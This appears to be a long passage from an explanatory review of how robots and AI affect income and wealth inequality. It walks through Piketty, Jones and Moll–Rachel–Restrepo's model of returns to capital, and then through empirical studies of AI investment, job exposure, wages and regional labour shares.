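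Another test gave every country Germany's robot exposure. The paper contradicts itself on whether inequality would then have risen more or less than it actually did. It reports that benefits in eastern Europe would have absorbed more of the German shock than of each country's own, because the German shock raised inequality mainly through lost jobs. Benefit systems respond strongly to job losses, so the same system can absorb more or less of a shock depending on whether robots reduce employment or pay.

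Unemployment benefits matter more where minimum wages and unions lead employers to cut jobs instead of pay, as they may have done when computers spread in Europe. Doorley and colleagues found nearly the same wage effect in eastern and western Europe, but the margin of error is wide enough that the western effect could be close to zero or twice the eastern one.

A rough calculation from the German figures suggests that robots would have raised the Gini of disposable income by almost 2 per cent if benefits had absorbed half as much, and by almost 4 per cent if they had absorbed nothing. Both increases would exceed the largest effect in the study but remain far below Hungary's actual rise. Weak benefits alone would not produce a large increase in inequality from a shock as small as that from robots. A technology that displaced several times as many workers could produce a large increase, and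 would also cost the public budget far more.

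## How automation could concentrate wealth: the theory of 2014 to 2022

The simulations of robots and household income in Europe left out profits and dividends, so they could not show whether automation makes fortunes grow. The theory linking automation to growing fortunes began with Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), although the book was mostly about the history of wealth and hardly about machines. Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate when r, the yearly return on wealth, is well above g, the growth rate of the economy. If a fortune earns 5 per cent a year and its owners reinvest all the earnings, while the economy grows at 2 per cent a year, then after 30 years the fortune is 4.3 times as large and the economy 1.8 times as large.

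A return on capital (r) above the growth rate (g) does not create inequality by itself. Piketty (2015), in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, pointed out that r is above g even in textbook models where every family owns the same amount. With r at 5 per cent and g at 1 per cent, each family keeps pace with the economy by reinvesting a fifth of its capital income, so wealth stays equal. Inequality starts when families differ in how many heirs they have, how much they save, and whether they invest well or go bankrupt. A larger gap between r and g then amplifies these differences, up to a limit. In Piketty's simulations, the top 1 per cent owns 20 to 30 per cent of all wealth when the gap is 2 percentage points, and 50 to 60 per cent when it is 3 points.

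### Pareto tails and the missing piece

Economists describe the top of the distribution with a Pareto distribution, in which top groups resemble each other at every level. The richest 1 per cent receive the same part of the richest 10 per cent's total as the richest 0.1 per cent receive of the richest 1 per cent's. If the whole distribution has this form, one number η, the tail inequality, gives every top share:

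share of the top fraction q = q^(1 − η)

With η at 0.50, the top 1 per cent get 10 per cent of the total, and with η at 0.67 they get 22 per cent. Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, explained why this pattern is so common. It appears whenever people's wealth grows at a steady rate for a random length of time, until death or some other event ends the growth. In a simple version for wealth:

η = (return − growth − wealth tax − part of wealth spent) / (population growth + death rate)

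η is the rate at which a surviving fortune outgrows the average, divided by the rate at which newcomers enter the population, which is population growth plus the death rate. Suppose the first rate is 1.5 per cent, population growth is 1 per cent and the death rate is 2 per cent. Then η is 0.50. If population growth stops and nothing else changes, η rises to 0.75.

But the return and spending also respond to population growth and taxes. Jones showed that, under one set of assumptions about saving and public spending, the formula simplifies to population growth divided by the sum of population growth and the death rate. The same end to population growth then lowers η from 0.33 to zero, and a wealth tax has no effect on η. Predicting how wealth inequality will change therefore requires a theory of what determines r, in addition to the value of r − g.

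### From automation to the return on wealth

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) developed such a theory, centred on automation, in *Uneven Growth*. Automation raises firms' demand for capital because machines take over tasks that firms used to pay workers to do. Whether this permanently raises the return on capital depends on how savers respond.

In the textbook model, savers eventually supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return, which economists call a perfectly elastic supply of capital. If automation lifts the return above the rate that just compensates people for waiting to spend, everyone saves more, machines accumulate, and the return falls back. Capital owners therefore gain only temporarily, and in the long run workers receive all the productivity gains.

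Moll and colleagues changed one assumption. In their basic model, each household runs a constant risk of losing all its wealth and having to start again from its wages. This can stand for a death without heirs, an heir who spends everything, or a business that fails. Other households have to replace the lost wealth through saving. In a steady state, the two amounts are equal:

(r − ρ)/σ × (capital + present value of future wages) = p × capital

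On the left is the wealth that households add each year, and on the right is the wealth that they lose. Capital's part of the sum in brackets is the same as its part of national income, so the equation simplifies to:

r − ρ = pσα

Here r is the yearly return on wealth, ρ is the discount rate (the yearly rate at which households mark down future consumption relative to present consumption), and p is the yearly rate of wealth loss. The parameter σ measures how strongly households dislike postponing consumption, so a higher σ means they need a higher return to save at a given pace. The net capital share, α, is the part of national income after depreciation that goes to owners of capital.

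With the values Moll and colleagues use for the United States (p = 4.5 per cent and σ = 2), the return is 1.8 percentage points above the discount rate when the net capital share is 20 per cent, and 2.7 points above it if automation raises the share to 30 per cent. The return rises because a more capital-intensive economy needs more wealth relative to wages, and people who repeatedly start from nothing will accumulate that wealth only if saving earns a higher return.

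Existing fortunes then grow faster. While a household escapes losses, its wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ, which equals pα by the equation above. Under Jones's rule, tail inequality is this growth rate divided by p, the rate at which growth ends, so it equals α. The top 1 per cent are the households that have gone about a century without a loss, counting earlier generations. They have at least 2.5 times their starting wealth if α is 20 per cent, and at least 4 times if α is 30 per cent.

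This effect is separate from the one in the labour share section, where income moves from wages to capital but the ownership of capital stays the same. In 1980 the top 1 per cent of Americans received 15.3 per cent of capital income and 8.3 per cent of labour income. Moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would raise their share of total income by 0.07 points, and moving 8 points would raise it by just over half a point. Their share rose from 10 to 20 per cent between 1980 and 2012. If automation is an important cause of that rise, it must have changed who owns capital or how unequal wages are.

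### Why wages can stagnate

The higher return also takes something from workers. A gain in productivity has to go either to them or to the suppliers of capital:

productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of capital

Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 per cent and the gross capital share is 34.5 per cent. In the textbook model, the cost of capital does not change in the long run, so the average wage rises by 3.8 per cent. If the return to capital instead rises by one percentage point, the yearly cost of capital, including depreciation, rises from 11.5 to 12.5 per cent, an increase of 8.7 per cent. Capital owners then receive more than the whole productivity gain, so the average wage falls by about 0.8 per cent.

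Wages fall in this model because automation raises productivity only a little. Moll and colleagues assume that an automated task costs 30 per cent less when done by a machine than by a worker, in line with studies of industrial robots. A technology that saved much more could raise both the return on wealth and the average wage, although workers whose tasks it took over might still lose.

The increase in the return is less certain than the equation implies. Moll and colleagues chose p so that a return one percentage point higher raises the supply of capital by roughly 50 per cent in the long run. Most estimates suggest that savers respond less than this, which would make the effect on returns larger. But the model also leaves out forces that would make the effect smaller. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that if automation moves income towards people who save more of it, the supply of capital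 grows too, which holds the return down. Automation may also lower the return on productive capital by making older equipment depreciate faster, as it does in the model in Bayraktar (2026), *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. Whether households gain then depends partly on how much of the profit from automation they own.

### The calibration to the United States

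The basic model produces a tail inequality of about 0.2, far below the 0.7 or so in American incomes. Moll and colleagues therefore added risk. In the extended model, 6.6 per cent of households are investors who can own businesses, with returns that vary from year to year, while everyone else holds only safe bonds. A run of good years makes some investors extremely rich. The measure that drives tail inequality is now the return gap:

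return gap = return on investors' wealth − ρ − σg

It becomes Piketty's r − g in the special case where σ is 1 and ρ is zero.

They then modelled a case in which the automation of routine jobs caused the entire fall in the American labour share between 1980 and 2014. They divided this automation among workers at each wage level according to how routine their jobs were, and compared the steady states before and after it.

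| United States in the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gross capital share | 34.5% | 42.8% |
| Return gap, percentage points | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Tail inequality of income | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Top 1 per cent's part of the top decile's income | 35% | 45% |

The last row follows from the Pareto formula. Tail inequality rises by about 75 per cent of the increase that Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated from American data. Incomes rise by about 55 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent and fall by 5 to 10 per cent for the poorer half. Real wages fall by 10 per cent for workers a quarter of the way up the wage scale.

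The 75 per cent figure is best read as an upper estimate of automation's contribution. Moll and colleagues set the starting value of 0.54 to match the data, so only the increase tests the model. They attribute the whole fall in the labour share to automation, although rising markups may explain some of it. In the model, higher markups and lower taxes on capital have exactly the same effect on top inequality as automation if they raise owners' after-tax share of income by the same amount. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence for a link between the capital share and top incomes than for automation as the cause.

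The result is also about income. In this model, income and wealth have the same tail inequality, but American wealth is far more concentrated than American income. Jones puts the top 1 per cent's share in 2010 at 35 to 40 per cent of wealth and about 17 per cent of income. If the model matches the tail inequality of income, it must therefore understate that of wealth.

The model is also much too slow. With σ at 2, a return gap 1.2 points wider makes a surviving fortune grow 0.6 points faster each year. Over the 34 years from 1980 to 2014, that makes the fortune about 23 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. The model would take generations to reach the steady state in the table, but top incomes rose within three decades. Moll and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which affects most models of this kind. The most likely remedy is to let some people in the model earn persistently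 higher returns than others.

The model is also weak on labour income, because it has wages contributing little or nothing to the growth of the highest incomes. Piketty attributes most of the rise in American top income shares between 1980 and 2010 to earnings, including the pay of senior managers. Moll and colleagues estimate that capital accounts for between 30 and 70 per cent of income growth at the very top. Part of the disagreement concerns certain private companies whose profits count as their owners' personal income. Some economists regard most of this income as pay for the owners' work.

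### The problem of falling interest rates

A theory in which automation raises returns has to explain why interest rates fell. Moll and colleagues use an estimate of the American safe rate that fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020. In the extended model, automation raises the safe rate slightly, so other forces must have pushed it down, and they point to ageing populations, high saving abroad and slower productivity growth.

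Their main answer is that the rich do not live off safe bonds. By three measures, the return on American business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Many rich investors also borrow, directly or through the companies they own, so they gain when safe rates fall. In 1980 they controlled about $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of their own wealth. At that ratio, if the return on capital rises from 7 to 7.5 per cent while the borrowing rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent, the return on investors' own money rises from 7.9 to 9.15 per cent (1.3 × 7.5 − 0.3 × 2). Nearly half of that increase comes from cheaper borrowing.

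Using figures for the top 1 per cent, Moll and colleagues estimate that since the 1980s the return on investors' whole portfolios has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points and the return gap by 1.5 to 3.5 points. The gap has risen more because economic growth has slowed, which widens it even without automation. The working paper version of *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) put the increase in the gap at 0.7 to 2 points for 1980 to 2007, so the size depends a good deal on the method and the years.

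This answer shows that falling interest rates do not refute the theory. It is weaker as positive evidence, because the return on business capital includes profits from market power and would have risen with markups even if no firm had automated anything. The measure also divides income by the cost of replacing the capital, rather than by the price investors pay for it. If a factory costs $100 million to rebuild and earns $8 million a year, its return by this measure is 8 per cent. Someone who buys the company's shares for $200 million earns only 4 per cent. The earlier owners made a large gain when the price doubled, but the model has no changes in asset prices, so it cannot describe such gains. Moll and colleagues report that returns on shares were stable or rising by most measures, though dividends relative to share prices have fallen since the 1980s.

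### Other reasons why wealth concentrates

Changes in taxation are the strongest alternative to automation as an explanation for the American case. Hubmer, Krusell and Smith (2020), in *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality*, simulated several possible causes together and found that the fall in tax progressivity since the late 1970s mattered most. The falling labour share and rising earnings inequality fell "far short of accounting for the data". This result is not directly comparable with the figure of 75 per cent, which concerns the tail of income and not wealth. The two studies also classify causes differently. Hubmer and colleagues treat changes in asset returns as a separate cause, so if automation raised returns, its effect would appear there and not under the labour share.

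In *Discussion of "Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality"*, Zidar (2020) agreed with that study that taxes, unequal returns and differences in what households own are all important. Unequal returns have large effects because they compound. Two households that each invest $100,000 for 30 years, one at 3 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, end up with about $243,000 and $432,000. Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues (2023) cite tax and bank records of millions of people that show large, lasting differences of this sort, even after adjusting for risk. Such differences would concentrate wealth even without automation. They would also make wealth concentration respond faster if automation raised the returns of the most successful investors.

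Saving rates and house prices can change the distribution of wealth even if the return on capital stays the same. Jones reports that saving by Americans below the top of the income distribution has declined, which reduces their share of wealth even if the rich save no more than before. House prices have been the main cause of changes in total wealth. In France, the value of housing grew from 85 per cent of national income in 1950 to 371 per cent in 2010, mainly because prices rose. The effect on concentration depends on who owns the homes. Where most families own one, higher prices help the middle relative to the top but leave tenants further behind.

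Piketty doubted that robots explained the rise in capital's share by 2015, partly because of housing. He argued that the important capital-intensive sectors were still traditional ones such as real estate and energy. Excluding land and housing, the value of capital relative to output has been fairly stable in France, Britain and the United States since the recovery from the Second World War. If automation had been so important, one might expect a boom in machinery, but Moll and colleagues reply that the boom should be modest. If the return on capital stayed the same, capital would have to grow by 25 per cent relative to output to raise its share from 34.5 to 43 per cent. In their model the return is higher, so 15 per cent is enough.

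Inheritance affects how long a fortune lasts. Large families split estates among more heirs than small families do, and inheritance taxes take a part at each death. The model of Moll and colleagues represents all of this with a single rate, p, at which fortunes dissipate. Oddly, in the basic version p affects tail inequality only through any effect it has on α. This is because more frequent dissipation breaks up fortunes sooner but also raises the return needed to replace them, and the two effects cancel. In the extended model, where luck with investments also matters, they do not cancel.

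### What the theory implies across countries

The calibration covers only the United States, although economists have since applied the model to AI in Britain. Across countries, the model's basic prediction is that top incomes should grow faster than other incomes where the net capital share rises, with a stronger effect higher up the income distribution. The Pareto formula gives the size of the effect if the distribution of wages does not change.

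In *Capital Shares and Income Inequality*, Bengtsson and Waldenström (2018) assembled data for comparing capital shares with income inequality in 15 countries, as far back as 1891. Moll and colleagues re-estimated the relation between the two in the form their own theory requires.

| Top group | Rise in its income share per extra point of net capital share: basic model | The same in the data |
|---|---|---|
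| 10 per cent | +2.3% | +1.6% |
| 1 per cent | +4.7% | +3.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | +7.2% | +6.7% |

These changes are proportional, not in percentage points. The agreement is good for such a simple model, but it does not show that automation, or even the capital share, was the cause. Between 1914 and 1945, war, inflation and nationalisation destroyed both large fortunes and capital income. Moving income to capital also had a much larger direct effect when ownership was more concentrated. The economist James Meade's estimates for Britain around 1959 imply that one more percentage point of capital share would have added 0.41 points to the top 1 per cent's income share. The equivalent figure for the United States in 1980 was 0.07 points. Bengtsson and Waldenström also found a stronger link with gross capital shares than with net ones, but the theory depends on net shares.

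In labour share figures that leave out housing and adjust for self-employment, only the United States and Canada among the seven largest rich economies show a big fall since 1970. The theory therefore predicts that top incomes rose faster than other incomes in these two countries, and that the gap grew much less in Germany, Italy or Japan, even though German and Japanese factories installed more robots per worker. It also implies that the number of robots is a poor guide to top inequality unless the robots raise the net capital share.

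Top inequality should also depend on how widely businesses are owned. With a net capital share of 15 per cent, the extended model's approximate formula gives a tail inequality of 0.66 when 6.6 per cent of households are investors, and 0.38 when twice as many are. The same wave of automation should therefore raise top inequality more in a country where a few families own most businesses than in one where ownership is widespread.

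International investment makes all these predictions harder to test, because Moll and colleagues model a closed economy. If savers can invest anywhere, returns in different countries tend to move together. Automation in American firms then also enriches a Swedish or Brazilian family that owns American shares, and a country's own adoption may do little to predict how fast its fortunes grow. A country panel with year effects would miss any rise in returns that all countries share. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, includes international ownership in a later model with unequal returns. In that model, the main problem for a country that hosts the owners of AI is inequality at home. When a country imports AI, part of the profit leaves and ownership of the country's capital gradually moves abroad. A test of the theory therefore needs data on who owns the automating firms,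 as well as on where the machines are.

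## Artificial intelligence before chatbots: investment, exposed jobs and incomes

The first economists who compared countries on AI had no data on who owned the automating firms, and hardly any on who used AI. Their figures mostly end between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI was then mostly software that made predictions from patterns in data, such as to flag suspicious payments, detect cancer or recommend products to online shoppers. Few firms used it, and it could not draft a contract or write a working program on request, as generative AI can. Generative AI may therefore have different effects from those the economists found.

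Economists used investment in AI, AI patents and the exposure of jobs to AI as substitutes for records of AI use. Investment and patents mainly show where companies develop AI, while exposure shows where employers could use it. Studies based on different measures can therefore disagree simply because some describe the makers of AI and others its possible users.

### AI investment and household incomes

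Cornelli, Frost and Mishra (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, services globalisation and income inequality*, related AI investment to household incomes in 86 countries between 2010 and 2019. They combined public and private sources into a new data set on AI investment, incomes and jobs. Higher AI investment was associated with a higher real income and a larger share of total income for the richest tenth of households, and with smaller shares for the poorest tenth and the tenth just below the median.

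A group's share of income can fall even when its income rises. Suppose a country's total income grows from 1,000 to 1,050, the income of the richest tenth from 300 to 330 and that of the poorest tenth from 30 to 31. The poorest tenth is better off, but its share drops from 3.00 to 2.95 per cent. The results for the three groups are also linked. The shares of all ten groups add up to 100 per cent, so a gain at the top must appear as a loss somewhere else, and the new information is that the loss extended to the middle.

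Cornelli and colleagues found that where AI investment was higher, productivity was higher, total employment was lower, and jobs shifted from mid-skill work to high-skill and managerial work. The labour share fell. They consider this consistent with skill-biased technological change and with a broader move of the economy towards services. Earlier studies linked a similar decline in mid-skill jobs to computers.

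AI investment was also associated with higher exports of modern services, such as software and finance, which companies can deliver over a network. This makes investment harder to use as a measure of automation. If an Israeli company raises money to build software that reads medical scans and sells it to American hospitals, the investment counts in Israel, but any hospital staff the software displaces are in the United States. The estimates may therefore reflect what happens to incomes in countries that build and sell AI much more than in countries that use it.

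AI investment also probably did not cause the whole change in incomes. It was a very small part of almost every economy in the 2010s, too small to have altered a country's income distribution much. A boom in technology companies could have attracted AI investors and raised top incomes in the same years without either causing the other.

The results by sector point to a similar problem. The link with inequality was especially strong for AI investment in real estate, network technology and robotics. During a property boom, investors put money into property software while landlords and developers earn more, even if the software changes nobody's income. Cornelli and colleagues describe their results as associations.

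### Whether inequality comes first

Inequality might also affect how much AI a country develops. Herrero (2026), in *AI and Inequality paradox*, examined both directions with data on AI research output and income inequality in 86 countries from 2000 to 2023. The method, a panel vector autoregression, estimates two equations together. In simplified form they are:

inequality = a × inequality last year + b × AI research last year + country effect + error

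AI research = c × AI research last year + d × inequality last year + country effect + error

If only b differs from zero, AI research predicts later inequality, but inequality does not predict later research. If only d differs from zero, the reverse is true. Herrero used System-GMM, a technique that takes earlier values of the variables as instruments, because including both country effects and last year's outcome in the same equation would otherwise bias the estimates.

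The two equations also show how a change spreads over time, a path economists call an impulse response. Suppose d is 2, so that one extra Gini point raises next year's AI research by 2 per cent, and that 90 per cent of any rise in inequality and 50 per cent of any rise in research carry over to the next year. If b is zero, a one-point jump in the Gini raises research by 2.0 per cent after one year, 2.8 per cent after two and 3.0 per cent after three, before the effect fades.

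Herrero found that a higher concentration of income led to less AI research in developed countries and more in developing ones. This is possibly because only wealthy families in poorer countries can afford the education that AI research requires, while inequality in richer countries keeps some talented people out of universities that would otherwise admit them. In developing countries, more research was also followed by higher inequality in the short term.

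If AI investment responds to inequality as research does, an ordinary country panel will overestimate AI's effect on inequality in developing countries and underestimate it in developed ones. A single coefficient for 86 countries combines the two errors, so the net bias could go either way. Research is an imperfect guide to investment, however, because investors can move money into a country within months, while a university needs years to train researchers. A change in inequality that comes before a change in research also doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a government that expands its technology sector may raise top salaries first and research output later.

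### Scoring jobs for exposure

A second group of studies compares occupations instead of countries, which requires a measure of AI for each job. One such measure is the number of online job advertisements that list AI skills. Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, point out that this detects AI only where workers need those skills. For example, it misses an insurer that buys a finished fraud detector and hires nobody.

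Georgieff and Hyee instead adapted an exposure score that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans had built for the United States. Felten and co-authors first measured progress between 2010 and 2015 in nine applications of AI, such as image recognition and reading comprehension. They then asked 200 online gig workers about each application in order to link it to human abilities, such as understanding speech. An occupation's exposure depends on how much it relies on the abilities in which AI has advanced:

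exposure = sum over abilities of (AI progress in the ability × its importance in the job)

Suppose there are only two abilities: understanding speech, where AI progress is 0.8, and manual dexterity, where it is 0.1. If speech has an importance of 0.9 for a lawyer and dexterity 0.1, the lawyer's exposure is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the importance is 0.3 and 0.8 for a cleaner, the cleaner's exposure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32.

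Georgieff and Hyee used an international survey of adults' skills to extend the score to 23 OECD countries, so a bookkeeper in Italy can have a different score from one in Finland. This partly corrects the usual assumption that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. The score covers tasks that AI could do directly, but not tasks that another technology could do with AI's help, such as picking fruit with a robot whose vision AI has improved.

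### Gaps between occupations and gaps within them

Wage inequality has two parts. One is the difference in average pay between occupations, such as analysts and cleaners, and the other is the spread of pay among people in the same occupation. For wages measured by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, the two add up exactly:

total variance = variance of occupation averages + average variance within occupations

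Here each occupation is weighted by the number of people in it. Suppose two analysts earn €40,000 and €60,000 a year and two cleaners earn €18,000 and €22,000. In thousands of euros, the occupation averages are 50 and 20, so the variance between occupations is 225. The variance is 100 among the analysts and 4 among the cleaners, an average of 52, so the total variance is 277. If AI changes the analysts' pay to €44,000 and €56,000, the average variance within occupations falls to 20, while the variance between them stays at 225.

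Georgieff (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and wage inequality*, studied both parts in 19 OECD countries from 2014 to 2018, using 36 occupations and an exposure score derived from that of Felten and co-authors. AI exposure had no association with an occupation's average wage growth. Low-paid occupations caught up somewhat in these years. According to the OECD's *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?*, a summary of the research, real wages grew by 11.6 per cent for assemblers and 9.5 per cent for personal service workers, but by only 2.7 per cent for chief executives. The OECD attributes the catch-up mostly to minimum wage increases.

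Georgieff measured wage inequality within occupations by the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage. This ratio grew by 1.5 percentage points less in occupations whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, which is about the difference in exposure between sales workers and managers.

The effect is small. If an occupation's low wage stays at €10 an hour and its high wage starts at €30, the ratio between them is 3. If that ratio grew by 2 per cent, the high wage would rise to €30.60. With one standard deviation more exposure, the ratio would grow by only 0.5 per cent and the high wage would rise to €30.15, which is 45 cents less.

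Georgieff suggests two explanations. AI systems often learn from the work of the best performers, so they may help weaker workers most, as happened in some later trials of generative AI. Alternatively, low performers may leave an occupation because they cannot adapt, which narrows the pay gap among those who stay. Job losses may have had the same effect among workers exposed to robots. The weakest workers would gain under the first explanation and lose under the second, but wage ratios alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

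The pay gap between young and prime-age workers did not narrow in exposed occupations. This is slight evidence against the idea that AI helped weaker workers catch up, because the least experienced workers, who should have gained most, tend to be young. Few firms used AI between 2014 and 2018, so exposed occupations may have changed for other reasons, and the OECD does not treat the relation as causal.

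Jaccoud (2025), in *Robots & AI exposure and wage inequality*, reached the opposite conclusion for AI. The study also covers 19 countries, all European, and uses a large survey of earnings. Wages varied more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the highest earners, and less in those more exposed to robots, especially among the lower-paid half. Jaccoud argues that AI makes the most skilled people in analytical work more productive, while robots mostly complement routine physical work, where workers differ less.

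The result for robots has some independent support. *Robots and Inequality Between and Within Occupations* uses two decades of American data to compare industries at the 25th and 75th percentiles of robot adoption. The higher level of adoption reduced inequality within occupations by 0.16 standard deviations but raised inequality between occupations by 0.07 standard deviations.

The disagreement over AI is harder to settle. Differences in exposure scores may not be the main reason for it, since Jaccoud thanks Georgieff for sharing exposure data. One possible reason is that measuring the level of inequality can give a different result from measuring its change. Suppose the ratio of high to low wages falls from 4.0 to 3.9 among managers, who are more exposed to AI, and stays at 2.5 among sales workers. A study of levels would find more inequality in the more exposed group, while a study of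 changes would find that inequality fell in that group and stayed the same in the other.

The measure of inequality could also matter. Georgieff's ratio leaves out wages above the 90th percentile. If AI helps weak lawyers catch up with average ones but lets a few top lawyers handle far more clients, the ratio can fall while the highest earners move further ahead of the rest, as Jaccoud found. This is a conjecture, and the evidence does not yet show whether early AI narrowed or widened pay gaps within occupations.

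### Jobs and hours

Wage gaps do not measure job losses or cuts in working hours. Georgieff and Hyee found no clear relation between an occupation's AI exposure and its employment growth in the 23 countries between 2012 and 2019. However, more exposed occupations gained more jobs where computer use was high. There is weaker evidence that average hours worked grew more slowly in more exposed occupations where computer use was low.

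Their explanation is that AI takes over part of a job and workers with good digital skills move to the more valuable tasks that remain. As in the insurance office, lower costs can then increase sales enough to keep or even add jobs. Workers with poor digital skills may be unable to move to those tasks. If so, early AI could have widened the gap in yearly earnings without affecting hourly wages. For example, someone who earns €15 an hour and goes from 38 hours a week to 36 loses about 5 per cent of their earnings.

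The absence of an overall effect on jobs does not necessarily conflict with the lower employment that Cornelli and colleagues found where AI investment was high. The study that found no overall effect compared occupations, so it would miss job losses common to all of them. Cornelli and colleagues compared countries, which could reveal such losses, but researchers using this method could also mistake the effects of a recession or a new labour law for an effect of AI.

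### AI patents and the labour share

Patents allow economists to follow AI in much smaller areas than countries. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, counted applications to the European Patent Office in AI fields, such as machine learning and speech recognition, for 273 regions from 2000 to 2017. They added up each region's applications over time and reduced the value of old ones each year, as economists do with machines. In simplified form, their regression is:

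log(labour share) = b × log(AI patents per worker) + controls + region effect + year effect + error

The full version also includes the previous year's values, so b is the long-run effect. In the simplest specification, b was −0.014, and about a fifth of the adjustment happened each year. Controlling for total factor productivity shrank the estimate to −0.005. That control may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI can lower the labour share by raising productivity faster than wages.

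Minniti and colleagues report that each doubling of AI patents per worker lowers the labour share by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent. They apparently took the coefficient b as the effect of a doubling, but a doubling raises the natural logarithm by only 0.69, so the correct range is about 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. They also report that an increase of one standard deviation from the average, from 7.4 to 28.8 patents per million workers, lowers a region's labour share by 4.1 per cent. With b at −0.014, that figure should be only 1.9 per cent.

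They estimate that AI development may have lowered the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52 per cent. Karabarbounis and Neiman reported a much larger worldwide fall of 5 points in the corporate labour share. If the concentration of capital income exceeds that of wages by 0.4, as in the earlier example, a 0.31-point fall in the labour share would raise the Gini coefficient by 0.12 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

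Many regions had hardly any AI patents. Half the observations are at or below 0.7 per million workers, and at least a quarter are at or close to zero. The regression uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one patent to every region's stock before dividing by the number of workers. A region with no AI patents and 500,000 workers therefore has a recorded value of 2 per million. If a recession cuts employment to 450,000, the value rises to 2.2, an increase of 11 per cent without any new patents. The researchers acknowledge that this method can cause bias and address it in their checks.

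The patent data also assign each patent to the applicant's region, often the site of a company's head office, which may be far from where the invention is used. If a Munich firm patents a system that it uses in Slovak factories, the patent is counted in Munich, and much of the profit may be recorded there too. The labour share in Munich could then fall even though no worker there lost a task to a machine.

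Housing and self-employment may also distort the result, as they did in the older debate on the labour share. The regional figures divide employees' pay by total output, so a technology boom that raises a city's rents or its number of freelancers would lower the measured labour share. Minniti and colleagues controlled for fixed capital, research spending and patents in other digital technologies, which makes it less likely that AI patents only reflect how innovative a region is overall.

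### Which workers lost income

Earlier economic models predict that AI will hold down the pay of highly educated workers most, because it does cognitive tasks, while industrial robots mainly replace people with little education. Minniti and colleagues found some support for this. AI patenting was associated with a lower share of income for all three education groups, but the effect was larger for workers with high and medium education. These two groups' shares of employment did not change, so the researchers conclude that their wages must have been held down. The least educated workers gained some employment, which partly offset their lower wages.

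The conclusion about wages is indirect because the researchers had wages by education level for industries in each country but not for each region. They estimated regional wages from each region's mix of industries and education. The data can therefore show that a region has more people in industries that pay graduates less, but not whether a Munich company pays its graduates less after it develops AI.

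In a follow-up, *AI innovation and labor market polarization*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) found that AI innovation lowered the total wage cost of highly skilled workers relative to that of low-skilled workers by nearly 7 per cent on average, through both pay and employment. If firms in a region spent €60 million on highly skilled workers and €20 million on low-skilled ones, this ratio would fall from 3.0 to about 2.8. The effect came mainly from regions in countries that specialise in AI.

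This fits poorly with the shift towards high-skill and managerial jobs in the 86-country study. A region can add graduate jobs while graduate pay falls, but Minniti and colleagues found no relation between AI patents and graduates' share of employment. The results could differ because the studies measure AI differently or because Minniti and colleagues cover only Europe, while the 86-country study includes many developing economies. Both studies did find a lower labour share where AI development was greater.

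### How household inequality can rise while pay gaps narrow

AI could have narrowed pay gaps within occupations, as Georgieff finds, and still have raised inequality between households, as Cornelli and colleagues find. The earlier example of two analysts and two cleaners can show how, if we add the owner of their company, whose only income is profit, and assume that all five live alone. AI helps the lower-paid analyst do almost the same work as the higher-paid one, so their pay moves closer together and the company earns more.

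| Yearly income, thousands of euros | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts | 40 and 60 | 44 and 56 |
| Two cleaners | 18 and 22 | 18 and 22 |
| Owner | 60 | 90 |
| **Measures of inequality** | | |
| Higher analyst's pay / lower analyst's pay | 1.50 | 1.27 |
| Analysts' average pay / cleaners' average pay | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Labour share | 70% | 61% |
| Share of the highest income | 30% | 39% |
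| Share of the middle income | 20% | 19% |
| Share of the lowest income | 9% | 8% |
| Gini coefficient of all five incomes | 0.24 | 0.31 |

A study of wages within occupations would find less inequality among analysts and no change in the gap between occupations, as Georgieff found. Household incomes would instead show a gain at the top and losses in the middle and at the bottom, as Cornelli and colleagues found. The lower labour share matches the findings of both the 86-country study and the European one.

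Job losses could also reconcile the results, because people who lose their jobs drop out of the wage statistics but still count in household incomes.

The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that either is causal. Its 50 per cent rise in profit is far larger than any rise AI is likely to have caused in the 2010s. It also assumes that the owner lives in the same country as the workers. If the owner lives abroad, only the four workers count in the national statistics, and their Gini coefficient falls from 0.26 to 0.24. A country that uses foreign-owned AI could therefore become slightly more equal, while inequality rises in the owner's country.

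## Direct evidence on wealth: AI capital, wealth records and share prices

Owners' gains from automation may appear in share prices long before they appear as income. But most economists who compare countries on AI have studied incomes, as Cornelli and colleagues did.

### AI capital in three economies

In *Artificial intelligence and wealth inequality*, Skare, Gavurova and Blažević Burić (2024) built a database of AI capital, the stock of AI that firms have accumulated through investment, for the United States, the European Union and Japan from 1995 to 2020. They found that higher AI adoption and a larger stock of AI capital were both associated with higher wealth inequality. They also found signs that income and wealth inequality reinforce each other.

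Their framework extends the Solow–Swan growth model, in which output depends on capital and labour, and capital grows when investment exceeds wear and tear. They added AI as a form of capital that can either replace workers or make them more productive. The textbook model has one saving rate for the whole economy and does not distinguish rich households from poor ones, so it can explain why AI capital accumulates but not who ends up owning it. The evidence on inequality therefore has to come from the regression.

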